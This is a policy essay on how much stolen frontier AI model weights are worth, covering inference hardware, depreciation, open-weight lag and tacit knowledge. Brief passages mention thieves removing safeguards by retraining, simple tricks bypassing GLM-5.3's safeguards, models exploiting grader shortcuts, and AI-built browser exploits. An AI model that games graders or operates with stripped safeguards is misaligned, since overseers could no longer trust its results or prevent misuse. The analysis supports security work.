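To run a model, a computer has to load the model's weights into the fast memory beside its processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the requirements for Kimi K2.6, which it ranked as the most capable open-weight model in May 2026. K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters at half a byte each, so its weights fill 500 GB. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 TB of fast memory, or about 186 GB per chip. Three chips could just hold the weights, and four would leave enough memory to run the model.

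A model stored at 2 TB, like the one in the earlier transfer example, would need at least 11 of these chips. Sastry and colleagues guess that each copy needs a few dozen chips, which would be enough for an even larger model. K2.6 would also fit on a standard server of eight older H100s, which have 80 GB each. At $2 per chip-hour, that server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

The spare memory holds a cache of intermediate results for the text the model has already read, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. K2.6 needs about 280 MB of cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB for a long programming session of 128,000 tokens. Four GB200s could hold the weights and the caches for around 50 such sessions.

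The other requirement is computation. As in the prediction step of training, each weight in use takes two operations per token, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × N_active,

where N_active is the number of parameters the model uses for that token. A further amount grows with the length of the conversation. K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes 64 billion operations per token. A GB200 can perform up to 10^16 operations a second at this precision, enough in theory for more than 150,000 tokens a second.

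Chips run far below that speed when a model is writing for one person, because the computer has to read the weights from memory again for every token. A whole rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all 500 GB of weights. Operators share that delay among many users by computing the next token for hundreds of conversations in a single pass. On Epoch AI's figures, adding users keeps raising a rack's output until there are about 870 with 8,000 tokens of text each, after which the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With 25,000 tokens each, the limit is about 130 users.

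A popular service can therefore produce each token much more cheaply than a thief with few users. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it would lack the chips and the economies of scale.

To serve a single user, a computer only has to read the parts of K2.6 that the next token needs, which is about 16 GB instead of 500 GB. Ordinary server memory can supply perhaps 500 GB a second, so a thief without AI chips might get up to 30 tokens a second. That is close to the speed of some commercial services, though the computer would take a long time to read long documents.

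### How many copies can 1,000 or 1,000,000 chips run?

An agent is a continuously running session of a model that works through tasks. The number of agents a thief can run is a better measure of how much work the thief can do than the number of loaded copies of the weights, because one loaded copy can serve many conversations at once.

Epoch AI checked its theory against 111 test runs of K2.6's predecessor, which appears to have the same design. It then estimated that if all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of text per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The table divides those totals by the number of chips, then by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI assumes is the slowest speed users will accept.

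| Use of Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded copies, at four chips each | 250 | 250,000 |
| Conversations with 8,000 tokens of text | 170,000 | 170 million |
| Agents with 25,000 tokens of text | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Agents with 128,000 tokens of text | 4,200 | 4.2 million |

The figures for agents may be too low because Epoch AI's calculation treats every request as new. An agent resends mostly the same text at each step, so the computer can reuse its cache. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a test of how many programming agents a system can serve, uses recorded sessions of up to 200 steps.

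On the other hand, K2.6 is small for a frontier model. Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, give some idea of how much more hardware a more capable model needs. They estimate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, but only tens to hundreds of millions based on today's most capable models. Their figures for working hours imply 33 to 167 million of these more capable agents, so each takes 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a V4 Pro agent.

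If the same ratio holds for the 25,000-token row, a thief with 1,000 chips could run roughly 900 to 4,400 frontier agents, and the model's owner, with a million chips, could run 900,000 to 4.4 million. An agent that never stops works as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees, so the thief would have the working hours of a large organisation, with some 3,700 to 19,000 full-time employees, although hours don't measure the quality of the work.

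### Ord's case that stolen weights are losing value

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the need to run a model could make its weights much less worth stealing if most of the growth in computation went into inference, or running models. OpenAI had recently released o1, a model that gave better answers when it spent more computation reasoning before it replied. Employees at leading companies were also reporting disappointing gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

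Ord used a rule of thumb in which ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training. Suppose training stays at the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference per question. A thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord thought was falling to about a quarter each year. To match the frontier, the thief must also pay for the extra inference on every question. The same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies, or the same number at 1 percent of the speed.

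Ord's appendix gives a formula for the total computation over a model's life:

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask, and I the number of tokens the model writes per answer. He leaves out the constants, which are about 6 for training and 2 for inference. If they are put back and post-training is ignored, the share of the total that a thief avoids paying is

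share saved = 3D / (3D + dI).

Ord takes D as 10^13 for a GPT-4-level model. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a thief with ten billion questions saves only about 3 percent of the total computation, while a thief with a million questions saves more than 99 percent. The argument is therefore strong for anyone who wants to run a mass service and very weak for anyone with a short list of hard problems. Ord makes a similar point, that a user with one question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the inference added noticeably to the total computation.

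At the speeds the table is based on, 1,000 chips running K2.6 would take between 16 hours and eight days to answer a million such questions, depending on how much text the model has to keep in context.

### Where did the extra inference go?

Developers kept enlarging their training runs beyond the level of GPT-4. Ord had allowed for this, and he also described a second case in which developers use the extra inference during training.

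His example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. It started with an untrained network, which guided a search through thousands of possible continuations. This search found better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves, which is a form of distillation. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Each round used about 25,000 games, and the longest run lasted 40 days.

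Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human. A thief who copied the network could have played at the professional level with very little computing power, because DeepMind had already run the searches needed to train it. To play at the superhuman level, the thief would still have needed the computing power to search on every move.

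Language models now gain from both kinds of inference, as Ord expected. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems, and a thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of that computation. Growth in this kind of inference makes stolen weights more valuable, the opposite of the effect in Ord's first case.

Prices suggest that newer models need much less inference to reach an old standard. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3 model did it for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that 725-fold fall. Smaller models, shorter reasoning and lower profit margins could all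 have contributed, so the fall does not show how much came from distillation alone.

Ord has also argued that harder problems will keep inference expensive, since every user has to pay for it again. Epoch AI replied that his logic was sound but his assumptions were wrong, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of the exchange. Good evidence supports the reply for any fixed task, but people keep giving models harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. For work at that intensity, the weights are still of limited use without a great many chips, as Ord originally argued.

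### Uses that need a few copies

Finding flaws in software is one harm that needs little hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about two and a half days.

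This kind of work also benefits from extra inference. Ord notes that more reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check whether an attack on a browser works. A thief can therefore leave a stolen model working on one valuable target for weeks. Ord thought someone might eventually use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks, though he warned that many methods stop improving well before that.

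Helping someone make a weapon may take even less computation. Someone trying to make a pathogen might ask a few thousand questions over several months, which one server could easily answer. The main difference from using a company's own service is that nobody would be monitoring the questions. Banerjee expects a thief to remove the model's safeguards by further training, after which it would help with bioterrorism, weapons development or mass surveillance.

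A government wouldn't need a large data centre to sort messages for surveillance, even for tens of millions of people. A model reads much faster than it writes, because the computer can process all the words of a document together. On Epoch AI's figures, and allowing for typical inefficiency, one 72-chip rack running K2.6 would read 8,000 tokens in about 1.5 milliseconds. In a day it could read that much about each of 56 million people, as long as it wrote only a word or two about most of them. The government would still need to collect the messages.

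### Uses that need millions

Economic output depends on the number of agents. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post, argues that AI able to do any job as well as a person would hardly change the world at first if each copy were very expensive to run. A hundred million cheap copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The thief with 1,000 chips could run enough copies to supply at most about 0.01 percent of that workforce's hours. A million chips would supply roughly 3 to 14 percent.

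Military uses of AI vary widely in how many chips they need. A few hundred agents might be enough to help one headquarters plan an operation, and a state with 1,000 chips could run them. But the state would need between 110,000 and 570,000 chips to give each of 500,000 soldiers and officials a frontier agent that works constantly, and more to analyze drone video or satellite images.

A shortage of chips may hurt a thief most in automated AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast, and argues that a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold and might leap ahead. That assumes the thief can run as many copies per researcher as the owner does. Copies working as research agents also need chips to test their ideas for training better models. A thief with 1,000 chips who used half of them to run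 agents would have at least 450 agents competing for the other 500 chips. Some experiments are small enough to run under those conditions, but a frontier training run needs far more chips.

A state with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly China's share, is in a much better position than this thief because it could run both millions of agents and large experiments.

### Does cheaper AI make chips matter less?

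The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye put the average decline at about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The yearly decline was 16- to 19-fold on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study with a wider range, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

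If the average rate continued, work that now takes a million chips would take about 1,000 in under three years, but a thief would probably gain less than that. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. That part of the price drop would not reduce the number of chips the work requires.

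Most of the decline also comes from new models replacing old ones. A stolen model stays the same size and needs the same number of operations per token, so its running cost falls only as chips and serving software improve. For example, speculative decoding has a small model draft several tokens, which the large one checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. A thief could copy that technique, but would have to find or train a newer model to get the full 13-fold decline.

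Newer chips help more, if the thief can buy them. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Artificial Analysis found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, could run far more agents per chip and per megawatt than the previous generation. A thief with only older chips would miss these gains, while the model's owner added new chips every quarter.

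Even with this growth, spare capacity may be hard to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the world could produce with a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. It therefore expected the price of using large models to rise, and Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. Higher chip rents would hurt a thief who needed 100,000 chips far more than one who needed eight. If an attack like those on Firefox cost $1,000 in 2026, the same attack one year later would cost about $80 at the average rate of decline and about $210 at the slower one, so the price of chips would hardly deter anyone planning it.

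## How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A warhead's destructive power does not depend on what anyone else builds, although a rival may find ways to shoot down the missile that carries it. The plutonium-239 in its core has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so less than 0.2 percent of it decays in 50 years. Other parts age faster. Many modern designs boost the explosion with tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years and needs regular replacement.

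A stolen model will give much the same answers in ten years as it does today, but it loses competitive value because other developers keep producing better ones. How quickly it does so depends mainly on how far behind the thief was and whether the thief can improve the copy.

### A thief eight months behind

Suppose a thief's best model is as good as the leader's best model of eight months ago. It steals the leader's newest model, which closes the gap at once. If it then improves the copy at a fraction r of the leader's speed, the gap after t months is (1 − r) × t, and the old eight-month gap returns when

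t = 8 / (1 − r).

| Thief's speed, compared with the leader's | Gap eight months after the theft | Old gap returns after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | 4 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 2 months | 32 months |
| Equal | None | Never |

The thief in the first row has only a snapshot, a copy of the model as it stood on the day of the theft. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show how quickly a snapshot falls behind. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind the best closed models (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The file did not change after that, so its lag grew by one day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December.

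A thief can still be better off for the theft after the old gap returns. If its own programme would have stayed eight months behind the leader, the theft has no lasting benefit in the first two rows. But if it could only ever move at half the leader's speed, then without the theft it would be 16 months behind after 16 months, instead of eight.

This calculation assumes that the thief can use the copy immediately and that the leader improves steadily. If the thief needs three months to steal the weights and get them running, a snapshot gives it five months of benefit instead of eight. Progress also comes in jumps. A model stolen for its hacking ability in March 2026 would have looked much weaker a month later, when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced two models with some of the largest gains in hacking ability that British government testers had seen.

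Another measure of the loss is the cost of training an equally good model from scratch. The earlier estimates for better methods and cheaper chips imply that this cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. Matching a model that cost $700 million to train would therefore cost about $170 million after one year and $40 million after two, provided the thief knew the newer methods.

### How far behind are the followers?

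Analysts usually measure the gap using open-weight models, which anyone can test and which come mostly from China. They find the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model on a set of tests, then measure the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI and Raschka each use a broad index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR, which rates models by how long their hardest tasks would take a person. Two government bodies run their own tests: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for hacking alone.

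| Source | Ability | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
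| Raschka | General, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 6 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so it is smallest just after a strong open model comes out and grows until the next one. The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also put models in a simulated company network and asked them to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

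Public tests may also overstate the abilities of trailing models, because the questions circulate online and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a new software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

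It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so its newer figure is a shorter lag. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year.

One such forecast, for 3 December 2026, has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a trend line through one popular index, and it reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was 93 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to any measurement that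 uses one set of tests throughout, since each test belongs to a particular era. They add that a good score doesn't guarantee useful work. In their view, nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's fortune.

Estimates of China's overall position differ more widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* contrasts David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who put the American lead in June 2026 at six to nine months, with Stanford, which found that Chinese models had largely erased it. The two views are partly compatible, because Stanford compared quality and Sacks compared dates. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, about 8 percent below the leader's 368, but that gap still amounted to three months.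 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned that Chinese companies might have much better models in private. If they do, stealing an American one would gain them less than published comparisons suggest.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Hacking is the clearest dated example of an ability spreading. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models. Anthropic called it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company offered it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

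Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It too gave access first to selected security partners, but Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to release the model publicly about two weeks later. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

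The two announcements were 129 days apart. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic revealed it would have had four or five months before anyone could download a model of roughly similar ability. Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics found it on a par with Mythos Preview in a range of hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could watch for misuse.

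Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open rivals as dangerous, so its comparison needs checking against others. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, which compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were almost level at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 and 83.8 percent. But on a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, and in a six-hour trial GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks while Mythos 5 completed 247.

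Barry's lag of six to seven months is harder to interpret because it is unclear which date to count back from. Counting from August would put GLM-5.3 level with the best models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. But Mantell and Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 that it matched the top closed models of six to seven months before. That points to late March or April, which fits Anthropic's account fairly well.

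A model that is slightly behind in general ability can also be further behind in a dangerous skill. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, the model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index. Yet American and British government testers found in July that it could not make a target computer run arbitrary code, the most severe result, on any of 41 attack tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

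### Is a theft worth months or years?

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of how to protect weights, accepts that newer models reduce a stolen one's value in competition between countries. But he says the theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. Banerjee, who is more sceptical, can imagine a country paying more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they would be worth it if a free open-weight model were only a couple of months behind.

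The two views assume different alternatives for the attacker. A state that could use only its own models and worked at a quarter of the leader's speed would need 32 months to make eight months of the leader's progress, so a theft would save it years. But such a state can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so stealing the best public model saves it perhaps three to seven months. On current evidence, Banerjee is right about models that companies have already released, although his argument relies on open developers continuing to publish their best work. When Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

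Banerjee himself says that stealing an unreleased model is different. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

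Published estimates of the lag leave out the leader's unreleased models, because they compare followers only with models that outsiders can test. Suppose the leader's internal models are five months ahead of its public ones. A follower three months behind the public frontier is then eight months behind the internal models, and stealing one would gain it eight months instead of three. Nobody has published the actual gap between internal and public models, and Mills's sources don't give one. It probably varies from month to month.

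Some employees at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but it would also make each model more worth stealing, since a spy could no longer get something nearly as good by waiting for the public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model isn't safe just because the company keeps it internal.

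### Harms that don't depend on the frontier

Nevo worries more about misuse than about competition. He says that if a model can help someone do something terrible, he doesn't care that its developer has a better one a few months later. The level of ability needed to cause such harm is fixed, as it is with a bomb, so a stolen model that has reached it stays dangerous.

The threshold at which a model becomes dangerous moves faster for some harms than for others. A model that can break into today's software may fail against next year's, because defenders will have repaired the flaws it can find. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have attacked systems before their owners fixed any of the 10,000 vulnerabilities, while someone who waited for GLM-5.3 faced software that defenders had been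 repairing for months. A model that could help to make a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer, because defences against a pathogen usually take much longer to prepare than a software patch.

Open-weight models also limit how much theft adds to these harms. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and anyone who runs an open model privately can bypass its safeguards entirely. If open models cross a given threshold six months after closed ones, a theft brings the danger forward by up to six months, which could still do great harm.

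A thief can also use a temporary advantage to gain a lasting one. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and is generally blamed on Russian intelligence. The hackers hid a back door in a company's software updates, which 18,000 organisations installed, and then chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including several US government departments. They had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed. They did this without a frontier model. A state that used a stolen one to enter hundreds of networks in the first few weeks after the theft could stay inside them long after the model was out of date.

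### Repeated theft

The depreciation sum assumes a single theft. A thief that steals each new model as it appears never falls far behind, even if it cannot improve any of them. If it steals one every m months and needs d months to get each copy running, its average gap is

d + m / 2.

If a state steals a public model every six months and needs one month to get each copy running, its lag behind the public frontier grows from one month to seven before the next copy is running, and averages four. The best open-weight models, which are free to download, lag by no more than that on average, so repeatedly stealing public models would gain a state little at present. If it stole internal models five months ahead of the public frontier, it would on average be one month ahead of anything the public could use.

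Stolen uranium accumulates, since a second 25 kg makes a second bomb. A second stolen model largely replaces the first.

Repeated theft requires the intruder to stay hidden or find a new way in each time. The SolarWinds hackers' 14 months would have been long enough to copy several generations of a company's models. Anthropic produced three versions of its flagship, Claude Fable, between June and November 2026. Banerjee thinks a state might get only one chance, because the company would tighten its security as soon as it found out, but he would not be surprised if the state got many. He also suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. This would catch a thief that sold access to the public, but not a military or intelligence agency that kept the copy to itself.

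### A stolen model that does research

The depreciation calculation also changes if the stolen model can speed up AI research, as in Banerjee's example of a fivefold gain. Suppose the leader and the thief would each make one unit of progress a month without the model's help, and the thief is eight units behind. Once the leader starts using the model, it makes five units a month.

| Thief's position | Thief's speed | Gap after one year |
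|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 unit a month | 56 units |
| Theft, with chips for a twofold speed-up | 2 units a month | 36 units |
| Theft, with chips for the full speed-up | 5 units a month | None |

In the middle row, the leader moves so fast that the original eight-unit gap returns in less than three months. After a year, the thief is still 20 units better off than it would have been without the theft, whereas a snapshot that could not help with research would have added at most eight. When the frontier moves faster, a stolen copy becomes obsolete sooner, but going without one also leaves a developer further behind.

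Banerjee's fivefold figure is hypothetical. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs. But writing about AI is different from building it, and according to Mills's sources, unreleased models have advanced rapidly in fields including AI research. To build a better successor with the stolen model's help, a thief would still need staff, data and working code as well as chips.

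## How much of frontier capability lies in people, data and organisation?

A thief who wants to build a successor to a stolen model needs a development pipeline, meaning the people, data, code, chips and routines that let an organisation keep producing better models. A rich enough thief can buy or rent the chips. Some of the rest leaves traces in the weights, but much of it does not.

### What the weights leave out

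Because the largest training runs are so expensive, developers usually test a new idea on small models first, plot how the error falls as compute grows, and extend the curve to the size they want. Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to judge which results to trust and which experiments should get chips next. Epoch AI estimates that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of several earlier frontier models, which gives some idea of what that judgment is worth.

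Training data is another scarce input. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, about 33 times what Nvidia used for Nemotron-4, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Anyone can collect public text, so a developer's advantage comes more from how it selects and cleans the text, and from material that it licenses or pays experts to write. A thief could copy the finished collection, but it is much bigger than the model. At about four bytes per token, Nemotron-4's 9 trillion tokens take up 36 TB, roughly 100 times as much as its weights at one byte per parameter.

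Reinforcement learning needs environments as well as text. An environment gives the model a task, a place to work on it, and a grader that checks whether it succeeded. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Good graders are hard to write because a model will learn to exploit any shortcut that earns the reward. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

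The training software has to keep a huge number of chips busy. If the chips in the earlier Grok 4 example averaged 20 percent of their peak speed instead of 40, the run would take eight months instead of four. Hardware also breaks. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, and at that rate a cluster of 120,000 would have one every 25 minutes. A team that hasn't learned to recover quickly would lose much of its computing power.

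Developers also need private tests to tell them whether a change has worked. Public ones can mislead, as they did with GLM-5.2.

| Part of the pipeline | What a thief can get from the weights | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | The number, size and arrangement of the layers | The designs that researchers rejected, and why |
| Training data | Some passages the model has memorised | The full collection and the rules for selecting it |
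| Environments | The skills the model learned in them | The tasks and graders |
| Code and infrastructure | The format in which the model runs | The software that trained it |
| Evaluation | Very little | The private tests and past results |
| Research judgment | The result of the final choices | The failed experiments, and a sense of what to try next |

The first row matters more than it may seem because access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out. A thief who finds an unusual arrangement of layers learns that it works at full scale, which the developer may have spent a great deal to establish.

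A rough sum shows how much chips can make up for missing know-how. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year, a developer whose methods are t years old needs

g^t

times as much compute as a rival with current ones. With g at about 3, methods six months old need 1.7 times the compute, and methods two years old need nine times. Conversely, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would need methods about two years ahead to draw level. The sum covers only results that both sets of methods can reach. Some ideas may make possible things that the old methods could not do at any affordable scale.

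### Can a country forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the best-known argument that nuclear know-how is hard to copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. If every country stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the skill would be lost even though the physics textbooks remained. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, since anyone who wanted one would have to repeat much of the original work.

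Some physicists underestimated the work needed to build a bomb at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

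American weapons designers interviewed in the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they estimated that these captured at most 95 percent of the physics and sometimes only half. They called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. For the rest they relied on judgment. Newcomers needed about five years to develop useful judgment and perhaps ten to develop it fully. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. The country had about fifty good designers.

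Early nuclear weapons programmes also struggled even when they could draw on work done at Los Alamos. Britain had more than twenty people there, and after the war they compiled a working manual from memory. The British copy of the Nagasaki bomb still took five years, longer than the original. It had a different core, and the team filled gaps between its explosive blocks with adhesive tape. When the United States founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the device.

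This evidence has problems, and MacKenzie acknowledges most of them. Every foreign programme had to produce fissile material as well as a design, so its total length is weak evidence of how hard the design was. Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar material. The designers were defending nuclear testing at the time, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from it. Apart from Livermore's, the new programmes' first tests all seem to have worked.

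The Nth Country Experiment also poses a problem for the argument, since its three novices produced a credible design, although they never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

The record better supports the weaker conclusion in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

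### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Tacit knowledge matters much less for running a stolen model than for building a bomb. Two warheads built from the same drawings are never quite identical, and designers at Livermore had to decide each month whether 150 to 200 nicked or scratched parts per weapon system were good enough to use. Every copy of a weights file is identical to the original, and an engineer who has run one large model can run another. The need for tacit knowledge protected the bomb's design because somebody still had to build the weapon, whereas a weights file is already a finished model.

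Training the next model is more like weapons design. A frontier run is expensive and rare, as a nuclear test was, and the people who plan it have to guess how well the results of small experiments will hold at full scale. But AI researchers can rebuild lost skill faster. They can record every number inside a network during training, stop the run, change one setting and start again, whereas weapons designers could not put instruments where they most needed them inside a bomb without stopping it from working. With enough chips, an AI team can also run more failed experiments in a month than a weapons laboratory could in a decade.

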